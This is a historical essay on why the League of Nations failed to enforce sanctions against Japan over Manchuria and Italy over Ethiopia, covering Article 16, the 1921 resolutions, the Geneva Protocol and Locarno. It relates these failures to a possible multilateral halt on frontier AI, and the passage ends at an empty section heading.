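# League of Nations enforcement failures over Manchuria and Abyssinia, and their bearing on a multilateral halt to frontier AI

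## The League of Nations, the two crises and the question for AI

The League of Nations was an association of states, based in Geneva, that tried to prevent war through joint action between 1920 and 1946. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, was part of the peace treaties that ended the First World War and came into force on 10 January 1920. Twice in the 1930s, a leading member attacked a weaker one. Japan began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, and the League imposed no sanctions (economic penalties such as bans on loans, imports or exports). Italy invaded Ethiopia, which Europeans then often called Abyssinia, in October 1935. This time members imposed partial sanctions, but Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital seven months later. The two cases are relevant to any plan for a group of states to make a great power give something up, including proposals for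 an international halt to the most advanced work in artificial intelligence.

### Collective security

The League rested on what is now called collective security, a promise by all members to act together against any member that attacks another. The historian Alan Sharp identifies two commitments in this idea. Members give up the use of force in their quarrels with one another, and they promise to use force, as a last resort, against any member that breaks the first commitment. The term "collective security" came into use only in the 1930s, and Woodrow Wilson, the American president who did most to create the League, did not use it.

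Allies join together against a danger from outside the group, and they usually know which state they are preparing to fight. Members of a collective security system guard against one another, so they cannot know in advance who the offender will be. It may be a valued trading partner, or a state whose help the others badly want against somebody else. Britain and France faced this problem in 1935, when Italy was the offender and Germany was the power they feared. Allies also share a fairly plain motive, since the enemy threatens each of them. A League member with no interests in East Africa had to be motivated by the general principle that aggression should not be rewarded, and to accept the losses that came with acting on it.

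Supporters of the League saw some of these difficulties early. In Article 10 of the Covenant, members undertook to preserve one another's territory and independence. Sharp reports that Gilbert Murray, who chaired the League of Nations Union, a British campaign group, thought this promise too broad for a prudent government to make and too vague for one to rely on. Lord Robert Cecil, who helped to draft the Covenant, worried that freezing every frontier might make the system rigid enough to endanger peace. Article 19 therefore allowed the Assembly to advise members to reconsider outdated treaties. This left it unclear which frontiers Article 10 protected. There was also no agreed test for who had started a war. The United Nations produced a definition of aggression only in 1974, and Sharp calls even that tentative.

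### The Council, the Assembly and the unanimity rule

The League had two political bodies, the Assembly and the Council, supported by a permanent staff of officials. Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which met each September. The Council was smaller and met about four times a year. Great powers held permanent seats, and the Assembly elected other states to the rest for three-year terms. In September 1931 the Council had five permanent and nine elected members. A state without a seat could send a representative to sit with the Council when it discussed matters affecting that state, so Ethiopia could argue its own case.

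A dispute could reach these bodies by more than one route. Under Article 11, any member could call for an urgent meeting of the Council about a war or a threat of war. Article 15 set out a more formal procedure, in which the Council first had to try to settle the dispute and, if it failed, publish a report with the facts and its recommendations. Either party could ask, within fourteen days, for the case to go to the Assembly instead. Article 16 backed both procedures by requiring members to cut economic ties with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. China and Ethiopia each began with Article 11 and later turned to Article 15, China after four months and Ethiopia after two.

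Most decisions of either body needed the agreement of every member present. *Essential Facts about the League of Nations* (1937), a public handbook by the League's staff, describes how practice had softened this rule. Members who stayed away or abstained did not count, so they could not block a decision. A bare majority could settle questions of procedure, including the appointment of a committee of inquiry. Under Article 15, the votes of the parties to the dispute did not count either.

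The Covenant did not specify whether the votes of parties to a dispute counted under several other articles, including Article 11, and lawyers disagreed. Some argued that since the drafters had excluded those votes in Article 15, they must have meant to count them everywhere else. Others replied that this would make several articles useless, because no state will vote for pressure on itself. In the Manchurian dispute, Japan refused in October 1931 to accept a draft resolution under Article 11 that set a date for withdrawing its troops, and the Council could not pass it. In February 1933, under Article 15, Japan voted against the Assembly's report and Siam abstained, but neither affected the outcome. *Events Leading Up to World War II*, a chronology that the U.S. House of Representatives published during that war, could therefore list the verdict as unanimous.

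According to the handbook, the unanimity rule had not obstructed the League's work in practice, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the October 1931 vote. The handbook did concede that unanimity often produced compromises that fully satisfied neither the majority nor the minority.

The League had no army or navy. At the peace conference in 1919, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois argued for a League backed by military force, but Wilson and Cecil rejected the idea. Wilson expected the League to work as "the organised moral force of men throughout the world", and Cecil said that its founders were relying on public opinion. If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, the Council could recommend what troops, ships or aircraft each government should contribute, but could not order them to be sent. Economic pressure also depended on national governments, which would have to stop their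 own firms and banks from trading and lending. The British navy would most likely have had to enforce any naval blockade.

### Who was in and who was out

The absence of the United States was serious because a British blockade of an aggressor might now run into American merchant ships that wished to go on trading. Wilson had insisted on placing the Covenant inside the peace treaties, so when the American Senate refused to ratify the treaty with Germany, in 1919 and again in 1920, it also kept the country out of the League. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, told the leaders of the British Empire in 1921 that a League without America would be useless. Upholding the Covenant fell mainly to Britain and France, which disagreed about much of it. France wanted a League that would hold Germany to the peace treaty, while British military chiefs wanted no open-ended commitments.

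When the Manchurian crisis began in September 1931, the permanent members of the League Council were Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union were outside the League. The Soviet Union joined in September 1934, with a permanent seat. Members could leave on two years' notice, and Japan, which gave notice in March 1933, ceased to be a member in March 1935. Germany gave notice in October 1933 and stopped taking part immediately, according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Its withdrawal took legal effect on 21 October 1935, less than three weeks after Italy invaded Ethiopia. So in October 1935 the only great powers taking part in the Council were Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Italy, which was itself the accused.

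China had belonged to the League since 1920 and Ethiopia since 1923, but their attackers, Japan in 1931 and Italy in 1935, each held a permanent seat on the Council that was supposed to protect them. Italy kept its seat throughout the Ethiopian war and gave notice of withdrawal only in December 1937.

### Manchuria, 1931–1933

The crisis began when officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, staged an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang. Japan said that Chinese soldiers had blown up the track.

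| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 1931 | Explosion on the railway near Mukden. Japanese troops attack the Chinese barracks and occupy the city by the next day. |
| 21 September 1931 | China appeals to the Council under Article 11. |
| 30 September 1931 | The Council notes Japan's promise to withdraw its troops as quickly as possible. |
| 24 October 1931 | Japan refuses a Council draft with a fixed date for the withdrawal. |
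| 19 November 1931 | Japanese troops occupy Tsitsihar, in northern Manchuria. |
| 10 December 1931 | The Council votes to send a commission of inquiry, which Japan itself had proposed in November. The Earl of Lytton, a British peer, later leads it. |
| 3 January 1932 | Japanese troops take Chinchow and drive the forces of the Chinese ruler of Manchuria out of the region. |
| 7 January 1932 | The United States announces a policy of non-recognition: it will not treat as lawful any arrangement obtained in breach of the treaty against war that it, China and Japan had signed. |
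| 28–29 January 1932 | Japanese forces attack part of Shanghai, far to the south. China now invokes Articles 10 and 15. |
| 9 March 1932 | Manchukuo, a new state under Japanese control, comes into being in Manchuria, with the last emperor of China at its head. |
| 11 March 1932 | The Assembly adopts non-recognition too, and appoints a Committee of Nineteen to report on the dispute. |
| 5 May 1932 | China and Japan sign an armistice for Shanghai. Japanese troops leave the city by the end of the month. |
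| 15 September 1932 | Japan formally recognises Manchukuo. |
| 2 October 1932 | The League publishes the Lytton commission's report. |
| 24 February 1933 | The Assembly adopts a report that finds against Japan. The Japanese delegation walks out. |
| 27 March 1933 | Japan gives notice that it will leave the League. |

The Chinese army put up almost no resistance, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, and Japan overran Manchuria within a few months. Japan had controlled the region's main cities for more than a year when the Assembly gave its verdict.

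### Ethiopia, 1934–1936

This crisis also started with an incident on disputed ground. In 1930 Italy had built a fort at Walwal, an oasis in the Ogaden region near the border between Ethiopia and Italian Somaliland. A clash there killed roughly 107 Ethiopians and 50 soldiers on the Italian side.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 1934 | Fighting breaks out at Walwal. Italy demands an apology and compensation. |
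| January 1935 | Ethiopia appeals to the League on 3 January and files a formal application under Article 11 on 15 January. |
| February 1935 | Italy begins to send large numbers of troops to its colonies on Ethiopia's borders. |
| 17 March 1935 | Ethiopia points to the Italian build-up and asks for the Article 15 procedure. |
| April 1935 | Britain, France and Italy meet at Stresa and align against German treaty-breaking (the Stresa Front). |
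| 25 May 1935 | Italy and Ethiopia agree in the Council to finish conciliation and arbitration by 25 August. |
| 3 September 1935 | The arbitrators hold neither side responsible for the Walwal clash. |
| 3 October 1935 | Italy invades Ethiopia. |
| 7 October 1935 | Every member of the Council except Italy finds that Italy has gone to war in breach of the Covenant. |
| 9–11 October 1935 | Most of the Assembly agrees, but Albania, Austria and Hungary hold back. A conference of members, the Co-ordination Committee, starts to prepare sanctions. |
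| 18 November 1935 | The sanctions take effect. Oil is not among them. |
| 8–9 December 1935 | The British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, agree on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. The press reveals it and a public outcry follows. |
| 12 February 1936 | A League committee of experts reports on a possible oil embargo. |
| 7 March 1936 | Germany sends troops into the Rhineland, its western border zone, in breach of the peace treaty. |
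| 20 April 1936 | The Council expresses regret that its attempts at conciliation have failed. |
| 5 May 1936 | Italian troops enter the capital, Addis Ababa. Italy proclaims its sovereignty over Ethiopia on 9 May. |
| 30 June 1936 | Haile Selassie, the exiled emperor of Ethiopia, addresses the Assembly. |
| 4–6 July 1936 | The Assembly recommends an end to sanctions, and the Co-ordination Committee proposes a date. |
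| 15 July 1936 | The sanctions end. |

League members judged Italy four days after it invaded Ethiopia, whereas they had taken seventeen months after Mukden to judge Japan. They had also had much more warning of the attack. Ethiopia first appealed to the League nine months before the invasion, and for most of that time Italy was openly shipping an army to East Africa. Until early September, the formal proceedings dealt largely with who was to blame for Walwal.

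### What Japan and Italy wanted

Japan wanted to secure its existing hold on Manchuria, which it feared losing. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, it had won wide economic and political interests there through wars with China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, and it kept troops at strategic points to protect them. In the late 1920s the Chinese Nationalists were uniting the country. Japanese militarists murdered Zhang Zuolin, a Manchurian warlord who had begun to resist Japan's demands, and his son promptly declared allegiance to the Nationalists. Manchuria was also rich in natural resources. It is less clear how far all of Japan's leaders shared the army's plan, because officers on the spot started the conquest, and the civilian cabinet in Tokyo fell in December 1931 after trying to mediate between the army and the League. In Italy the decision belonged to Benito Mussolini, the Fascist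 dictator, who wanted an empire in Africa. Ethiopia lay between two Italian colonies, Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, and had humiliated Italy by destroying an invading army at Adowa in 1896. In the summer of 1935 Britain and France offered Mussolini concessions in Ethiopia, but he turned them down. After the conquest he merged all three territories into one colony, Italian East Africa.

### The question for frontier AI

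Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. This work needs a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train AI systems (build them from data) or run them, and most compute comes from specialised chips. If a group of states came to think frontier AI too dangerous to continue and agreed to halt it, but one great power carried on, could the group make that power stop? A single dominant state might be able to do so alone, but the League had no such member, and a coalition for a halt might not have one either. The coalition's members would have to agree that the great power was still building, choose a penalty that hurt, and keep it in place while some of them lost money or needed that power's help elsewhere.

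## Article 16: how an automatic penalty became a choice for each state

Article 16 grew out of the Allied blockade of the First World War. The historian Nicholas Mulder, whose study of early sanctions is the subject of Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022), estimates that malnutrition made worse by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany and at least as many in Ottoman Greater Syria. After the war, officials on both sides believed that the blockade had decided the outcome. Mulder thinks they were wrong, but their belief helps explain why the Covenant relied so heavily on a ban on trade. International law offered no real precedent; the nearest was the "pacific blockade", in which a strong naval power closed a weaker state's ports without going to war, according to Amos Taylor's *Economic Sanctions and International Security* (1925), an American law review study.

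### The text of 1919

The penalty fell on any member that went to war in breach of Articles 12, 13 or 15, which did more to delay war than to forbid it. Under Article 12, members had to take a dangerous dispute to arbitration or to the Council, and then wait three months after the award or report before fighting. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. Articles 13 and 15 barred members from attacking a state that complied with an arbitral award, or with a Council report that everyone except the parties had approved. If the Council was divided, however, members kept the right to act as they thought necessary. A government that waited long enough could therefore go to war lawfully, without incurring the Article 16 penalty.

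The penalty also did not apply to a breach of Article 10, the promise to respect other members' territory. The Council could only give advice on such a breach. The penalty required a "resort to war", a term that the Covenant did not define and that Japan later took care to avoid.

If a member went to war in breach of these articles, the penalty was meant to be automatic. The offender had "ipso facto" (by that very fact) committed an act of war against every other member. In the text that the U.S. State Department reprints, the other members undertook "immediately" to end all trade and financial relations with the offender and to forbid all dealings between their nationals and its nationals. They also undertook to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of any other state, "whether a Member of the League or not", which in practice meant stopping other countries' ships.

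The article was much weaker on military force, which the Council could only recommend. In *The Geneva Protocol* (1925), David Hunter Miller, an American lawyer who had helped draft the Covenant, wrote that members did not have even a moral duty to send troops or ships. Members did promise to share the losses that sanctions caused, to help one another resist reprisals, and to let co-operating forces cross their territory.

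Finally, the Council could expel a member that had violated the Covenant, if every other state represented there agreed. It used this power once, against the Soviet Union in December 1939 after the attack on Finland, and never against Japan or Italy.

### The resolutions of October 1921

The Covenant did not specify who would decide that a breach had occurred, whether all members had to act at the same time and with equal force, or whose navy would blockade the offender's coast. At the end of 1920 the Assembly asked the Council to appoint an International Blockade Commission to study these problems. Its members were Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Cuba, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. On 4 October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions, based on the commission's report, about how Article 16 should work.

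Small states next to large ones had pressed hardest for changes. The Scandinavian countries wanted the Council to be able to excuse a member from part of the blockade if taking part would seriously endanger it. The Swedish government feared that a great power under blockade "might be tempted to occupy the territory of the smaller Power" to protect its supplies. The commission was willing to grant exemptions, but the Assembly would not let states exempt themselves. It accepted a Belgian proposal that let some states postpone their measures, but only if this helped the common plan or kept members' losses down.

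Switzerland had a different complaint, that the 1919 text banned dealings with an offending state's nationals wherever they lived. Foreigners made up about 15 percent of Switzerland's population, and its delegate, Giuseppe Motta, argued that the ban had to apply between territories or it would start an economic war inside his country. The French replied that during the war Germans in neutral countries had kept trading for Germany, so France and Britain had made nationality a test of who counted as an enemy trader. The Assembly's resolution made residence the test. After a French appeal, the Assembly drafted an amendment that used both tests, and a British version of 1924 required a ban on dealings with the offending state's residents but made a ban on dealings with its nationals optional.

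The longest-lasting change concerned who would decide whether a breach had occurred. Taylor recounts that the Dutch delegate insisted that each state be free to decide this for itself, with support from Britain and from Lord Robert Cecil, who was representing South Africa. Cecil added, however, that once the Council had told members that the duty to act had arisen, each was morally bound to work closely with the rest. Carlo Schanzer of Italy and Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought it dangerous to let each state decide when to start a blockade. Beneš wanted the Council alone to determine whether a breach had occurred and to order members to act.

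Beneš and Schanzer lost, and the fourth resolution made it each member's duty "to decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant has been committed". Under the same resolution, members could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking the treaty. A government that admitted a breach was therefore still legally obliged to act, but one that preferred not to act could decline to find a breach, and no one had the authority to overrule it.

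The other resolutions followed the same pattern. The Council would give an opinion on the breach and recommend a joint plan and a starting date. The commission had wanted the Council to "fix" the date, but the Assembly refused. Members could begin with mild pressure, withdrawing ambassadors but leaving consuls at their posts, and make it stricter if it had to continue for long. Cutting off a population's food was a last resort. The third resolution also recorded Cecil's distinction between an act of war and a state of war. The offender's attack allowed other members to fight but did not put them at war, and the League was to try economic pressure first.

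These resolutions were meant to be temporary. The Assembly had also voted for formal amendments to the Covenant. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations* (1922), an editorial comment in an American law journal, said Article 16 would be "practically rewritten". One amendment would have excluded the votes of the accused state and its victim when the Council judged whether there had been a breach. The amendments to Article 16 never came into force, so the resolutions stayed in use. During the crisis with Italy, the *Manchester Guardian* still printed all nineteen as the rules governing sanctions. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted them in December 1935 in *Economic Sanctions*, now in the online archive Papers Past.

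Many governments could not have acted "immediately" in any case. In replies to a League inquiry in 1921, France said it would need new legislation for a general ban on imports and exports, although a decree could stop certain classes of goods. Sweden needed legislation to stop its ships from trading with foreign ports, and Dutch emergency measures could last only a limited time. Finland, however, said its government could act without asking parliament. Under the last of the nineteen resolutions, the Council was to urge members to pass the necessary laws in advance.

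### One attack under both sets of rules

The League had 51 members in October 1921. If one of them attacked another, 49 would be left to impose the penalty.

| | 1919 text | 1921 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Has there been a breach? | The attack itself settles this | The Council gives an opinion, then each government decides |
| What stops? | All trade, finance and personal dealings | The measures that the Council recommends and each government adopts |
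| When? | Immediately | On a date that the Council recommends and each government accepts |
| Decisions by the Council | None | 3 |
| Decisions by the 49 governments | 49 | 147 |

The 49 decisions in the 1919 column do not appear in Article 16, but they were unavoidable. Someone in each capital had to conclude that the attack was a war and that it broke the Covenant before customs officers could turn goods away. The original penalty, though automatic in law, was therefore never automatic in practice. The 1921 rules made this hidden decision official and added two more for each government.

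Some of the 147 decisions mattered more than others, since most members sold the offender very little. Suppose ten suppliers mattered, and each decision was 90 per cent likely to favour sanctions, independently of the rest. If each supplier made one decision, the chance that all ten would take part is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With three decisions each, it falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and real governments do not decide independently, because they watch one another closely. A clear verdict from the Council could persuade most of them to act together, and in 1935 the sanctions took effect only six weeks after the Council's finding against Italy. But if a major supplier refused, others would have less reason to bear the cost.

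### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

Supporters of a firmer system tried again three years later. In September 1924 Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, and Édouard Herriot, his French counterpart, raised the problem of security in the Assembly, which had a treaty within a month. The Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, usually called the Geneva Protocol, banned almost every kind of war except self-defence and made arbitration compulsory. It also provided a test of who had started a war, which the League had lacked. As Miller read it, the aggressor was whichever state admitted to aggression, or refused an armistice once fighting had begun.

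The Council would then "call upon" the signatories to apply sanctions, which would bring their obligations into effect. Each would have to help "loyally and effectively", as far as its geography and armaments allowed. Miller considered this the League's first definite military commitment. He wrote that Britain could choose whether to send five destroyers or ten cruisers, but could not in good faith refuse to send even a gunboat.

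Beneš presented the sanctions clauses to the Assembly. He explained that a state wishing to escape its duties under the Covenant could ignore the Council's recommendations or hope that the Council would fail to reach unanimity. "Both these loopholes are now closed", he said. Under the Protocol, however, nobody had to act until the Council called, so it did not restore the automatic penalty of 1919. It was much closer to what Beneš had wanted in 1921, with the Council judging for everyone.

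All 48 members voting in the Assembly recommended the Protocol, but it could take effect only after thirteen members had ratified it, including at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and a disarmament conference had agreed on a plan. When Miller wrote, sixteen states had signed it and only Czechoslovakia had ratified it.

MacDonald's government fell that autumn, and the new Conservative government consulted the self-governing dominions of the British Empire. Their telegrams appear in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925). South Africa refused obligations it could not calculate in advance. New Zealand called the protocol "crudely and hurriedly drafted" and added that Britain needed to know exactly what it was promising, because it always kept its promises in letter and spirit. This is a serious argument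 against sweeping commitments, because the states that mean to keep them have the most reason to hesitate before signing.

On 12 March 1925 Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that Britain would not sign the Geneva Protocol. In the press summary *Geneva Protocol*, also in Papers Past, he said that the Covenant would give protection if members kept it, but people doubted whether they would, and he could not see how another treaty would help. Beneš replied the next day that all small nations longed for the Protocol, according to another report in Papers Past.

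Beneš and Chamberlain disagreed about why enforcement was in doubt. Beneš thought the wording was part of the danger, because an aggressor could count on other states to use any freedom the text left them. Chamberlain thought governments lacked the will and the means to act, and that no change in the text could supply either. His was the better explanation of the League's weakness, since a government determined to stay out could break even a strict promise. But his alternative, special arrangements for the places that most concerned particular powers, did nothing for a member whose neighbours had not made one.

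### The Locarno reading

The Locarno treaties of October 1925 were an arrangement of this kind. Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's frontiers with France and Belgium. No comparable guarantee covered China or Ethiopia.

Locarno loosened Article 16 further. The frontier treaty would take effect only when Germany joined the League, and Germany, which the peace treaty had largely disarmed, wanted to know what the article would require of it. According to *Locarno 1925*, a history by British Foreign Office historians, Germany's entry therefore required a collective note on the subject. The other governments at the conference agreed on the text, which appears with the *Final Protocol of the Locarno Conference, 1925*. Under the note, each member had to resist aggression "to an extent which is compatible with its military situation" and takes account of its geographical position.

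This wording came almost word for word from the Geneva Protocol, but its effect was different. In the Protocol, it adjusted how much a state had to do after the Council had called on it to act. The Locarno note included no such call and named nobody to judge what a member's situation allowed. The governments that wrote the note admitted that they could not speak for the League, but six of them, including Britain, France and Italy, had now put in writing that a member's duty depended on its circumstances. After 1936, several small states went further and declared that Article 16 no longer bound them.

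### Sanctions without the United States

The duty to stop outsiders' trade with an offender covered American trade, although the United States had never accepted the Covenant. Miller imagined Russia attacking Poland and the British fleet blockading Russia on the League's behalf. If the blockade led to war between Britain and Russia, the United States would have to accept that a war existed and would have only the ordinary rights of a neutral. If the blockade stayed peaceful, most legal writers would allow American ships to ignore it. Miller expected that the United States would probably claim this right, that League members would accept the claim, and that the blockade would lose much of its force.

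This made the policy of 1921 partly self-defeating. The Assembly had decided to try economic pressure before war, but the United States was legally free to disregard that pressure unless the League went to war.

On 5 January 1925 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told the British ambassador, Esme Howard, that the United States had always insisted on neutral rights. Hughes believed that only a ratified treaty could stop an American government from asserting them. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation* (1925) records Howard's concern that Britain might have to blockade a country and find itself opposed to American interests. Canada, which shared a long border with the United States, cited American absence from the League among its reasons for rejecting the Protocol, according to a press report held by the National Library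 of New Zealand. Chamberlain told the Council that economic sanctions might have had incalculable power, but that strong economies outside the League "changed all that".

The threat of Article 16 could still influence a small state. When Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania in 1921, David Lloyd George, then the British prime minister, asked the Council to prepare measures under the article, and the troops withdrew. Two years later Italy seized the Greek island of Corfu. Taylor counts this among the crises that seemed likely to bring Article 16 into operation, but a conference of Allied ambassadors settled it and the Council never had to act. The two cases suggest that members were readier to threaten a weak offender than a great power. Neither case tested the effect of American trade, so they cannot show that America's absence from the League made the difference.

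An automatic penalty was probably never credible against a great power that could buy from America. Britain would have had to risk a clash with the United States whatever the quarrel, and few governments could have believed that it would. American membership would have removed that risk, but it might not have made the penalty automatic. In November 1919 the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee proposed conditions for joining the League, one of which would have let the United States decide for itself whether an offending state's nationals living outside that state could keep doing business with Americans.

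## Why the League imposed no sanctions on Japan, 1931–1933

The League never voted on Article 16 during the Manchurian crisis. On 10 February 1932, when Japanese troops held every major city in Manchuria and were fighting in Shanghai, a British member of parliament asked whether the League Council had considered economic sanctions. Anthony Eden, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied, "This question has not arisen" (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 February 1932 vol 261 cc827-8*).

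### The appeal under Article 11

The explosion of 18 September 1931 did little damage. The historian Miklós Lojkó recounts that an express train passed over the spot soon afterwards, and that Japanese guns were shelling the nearby Chinese barracks within the hour. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese ruler of Manchuria, was in Peking. According to Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932*, Zhang told his troops to return their weapons to storage and not retaliate.

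China took the dispute to the League three days later under Article 11, which the Council had used in October 1925 to get Greek troops out of Bulgaria within about a week. Lord Robert Cecil, Britain's representative on the Council, cited this case as a model on 22 September, but on 25 September he agreed with the Japanese delegate that the dispute was primarily for China and Japan to settle. In *Viscount Cecil, the Government and the Far Eastern Crisis of 1931* (1971), Christopher Thorne found no instructions from London that would explain the change.

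Article 11 gave the Council wide freedom to act, but only if Japan agreed. Japan accepted the resolution of 30 September because it required so little. Japan would withdraw its troops to the zone along its railway "in proportion as the safety of the lives and property" of its nationals was assured (Lytton report, introduction, reprinted in the Chinese document collection *李顿调查团档案文献集*). The resolution set no date, so the army could put off leaving by saying that the area was still unsafe.

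In October the Council tried to set a deadline with a new draft that called on Japan to complete the withdrawal before the next meeting, on 16 November. To reassure Japan, the draft also provided that China would let representatives of other powers observe as it took back the territory, and that direct talks on the two countries' other disputes would follow (League of Nations, 1931). Japan wanted an agreement on basic principles before its troops left.

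On 24 October the Council voted on the draft resolution, with thirteen members in favour and Japan against. In *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1931), Lester, the Irish delegate, told his government that this was apparently the first roll-call vote on a draft resolution at a public Council meeting. He explained that because Japan had voted against it, the resolution did not bind the parties, but he thought Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat". He added that if Japan's troops had not left by 16 November, the Council would have to go further to keep its authority. The Council's president, Aristide Briand of France, declared the draft "adopted unanimously except for one vote". *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), an editorial comment in an American law journal, points out that the Assembly's final report treated the draft as not adopted.

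Japan's army meanwhile gained more ground between one League decision and the next.

| Step at Geneva or in the inquiry | What the Japanese army held |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1931: China appeals under Article 11 | Mukden, Changchun and other towns on or near the railway; troops enter Kirin, to the east, that day |
| 24 October 1931: vote on a deadline | Much the same area, but Japanese aircraft had bombed Chinchow, Zhang's temporary seat of government, on 8 October |
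| 10 December 1931: decision to send an inquiry | Tsitsihar, in the north, as well |
| 29 January 1932: China invokes Article 15 | Chinchow and almost all of the south; Harbin falls a week later |
| 20 April 1932: the commission reaches Manchuria | All the main cities, under a Manchukuo government six weeks old |
| 2 October 1932: the League publishes the Lytton report | The same cities, while Chinese irregulars fight on in the countryside |
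| 24 February 1933: the Assembly's verdict | Manchuria's three provinces and Shanhaikwan, on the road to Peking; the province of Jehol falls by early March |

### The inquiry

China asked for a neutral commission in September 1931. Japan opposed one, and Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, also disliked the idea. In a telegram of 24 September, which the web post *90 years ago today* reproduces, he wrote that Manchuria was quite unlike the Greek and Bulgarian case, which had concerned a border between two countries.

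On 21 November, two days after taking Tsitsihar, Japan itself proposed a commission of inquiry, on terms that suited it well. The commission could study almost anything, but it could not interfere with either side's military arrangements or take part in negotiations between them. Japan also reserved the right to act against "bandits and lawless elements" in Manchuria. China's delegate answered that the invasion had caused much of this lawlessness. Some of the League's strongest supporters were nevertheless delighted. Philip Noel-Baker, a British campaigner for the League quoted by Thorne, wrote on 7 December that the Japanese "would never dare to continue fighting" once the commission was on its way, but they attacked Chinchow later that month.

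The five commissioners came from Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the United States. The Europeans sailed on 3 February 1932 by way of New York and reached Tokyo on 29 February. Manchukuo came into being while they were in Japan. They then visited Shanghai, Nanking and Peking, where they lost more time because the Manchukuo authorities would not admit Wellington Koo, the Chinese diplomat attached to the inquiry. When they entered Manchuria on 20 April, more than four months had passed since the Council's decision and seven since the explosion.

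China did not wait for the commission. After Japan attacked Shanghai, China invoked Article 15, under which Japan's vote could not block a report. In February it asked for the case to be moved to the Assembly, where small states had most of the votes. The commission received no new instructions, so under the new procedure the League still depended on the slow inquiry for its facts.

### What the Lytton commission found

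The commissioners signed their report unanimously on 4 September 1932. They rejected Japan's main legal defence, finding that the army's operations on the night of 18 September 1931 were not legitimate self-defence. They also found that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. Japanese officers and officials had organised the new state, Japanese troops had made it possible, and Japanese advisers held the real power. According to Lojkó, the commission worked through 1,550 letters in Chinese and 400 in Russian. Nearly all the Chinese letters were hostile to Manchukuo.

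The commissioners also sympathised with Japan on several points. They accepted that each country had legitimate grievances and that Japan had real economic interests in Manchuria. They held that China had not done enough to suppress illegal acts in its boycott of Japanese goods, but they saw the value of a boycott to a country that could not otherwise resist attack. They declined to say whether an organised boycott was lawful.

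The Lytton Report left three larger questions open. It did not say who had set off the explosion, only that the damage could not justify military action. It allowed that the Japanese officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. And although it described the fighting as "war in disguise", it did not find that Japan had resorted to war in the sense of Article 16. The commission had been asked only to explain the dispute and suggest a settlement, and its members, who included a French general and a former German colonial governor, might not have agreed on anything harsher.

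The Lytton Report proposed a compromise. Manchuria would have wide autonomy under Chinese sovereignty, with foreign advisers, many of them Japanese, and a local police force would replace all the armies. Japan would keep its economic rights but lose the right to control Manchuria. This might have been a reasonable basis for talks in 1931. By the time the League published the report, Japan had already recognised Manchukuo as an independent state, and the plan required Japan to give up territory it securely controlled.

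### The vote of 24 February 1933

The Assembly debated the report in December 1932. *After the Enquiry*, a web history of the commission, reports that smaller states such as Ireland, Sweden, Spain and Czechoslovakia wanted a quick decision against Japan, while great powers such as Britain and France hoped to talk Japan into concessions. The talks failed, and on 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report of its own by 42 votes to one.

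The Assembly's report adopted the commission's account of the facts and went further on responsibility. The Assembly found that China bore no responsibility for events since 18 September 1931 and held that Japanese troops should return to the railway zone. It also declared it indisputable that Japan had seized a large part of Chinese territory by force "without any declaration of war". Time's *THE LEAGUE*, a news report from that month, observed that the draft never explicitly called Japan an aggressor. The report prescribed non-recognition of Manchukuo and further negotiations, with no penalty if Japan refused.

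Before the vote, Yosuke Matsuoka, the chief Japanese delegate, asked whether the United States would accept international control over the Panama Canal, or whether Britain would accept it over Egypt. After the vote, he led his delegation out. Within days the Japanese army invaded Jehol, a province that Japan regarded as part of Manchukuo.

The League's legal case was now at its strongest. China had accepted the report, so the Covenant barred Japan from going to war with China. The Covenant also barred any war within three months of the report, as the Assembly's president, Paul Hymans of Belgium, reminded the delegates after the vote. If the invasion of Jehol was a war, Japan had broken both rules and Article 16 applied.

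### Was it a war?

Neither Japan nor China had declared war or broken off diplomatic relations with the other. Japan described its operations as self-defence or as police work against bandits.

A body of League opinion supported Japan's caution. In 1927 the League's secretary-general had advised that whether two states were at war "depends upon their intention and not upon the nature of their acts". On this view, a government could bomb cities and occupy provinces without going to war, as long as neither it nor its victim chose to call this a war. The Covenant allowed this reading because its drafters had replaced "the use of armed force" with "war" in 1919, which David Hunter Miller regarded at the time as a change of wording.

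Lawyers disagreed about how much force a state could use without "resorting to war" under the Covenant. The British jurist Sir John Fischer Williams argued that resort to war meant resort to armed force. Lauterpacht (1934), in *"Resort to War" and the Interpretation of the Covenant*, took the middle position that some acts of force might count and others might not. He also pointed out that the Assembly had in effect admitted a breach of Article 10, the promise to protect members' territory, but had made no attempt to do what that article required.

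Japan had not declared war, which gave governments an excuse not to impose sanctions, but they could still have chosen to act. Under the resolutions of 1921, each member could decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant had occurred, and nothing prevented it from treating Japan's seventeen months of conquest as a war. In 1935 the Council treated Italy's attack on Ethiopia as a war under the same wording of the Covenant, although Italy had not declared one either.

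### How much a boycott could have hurt

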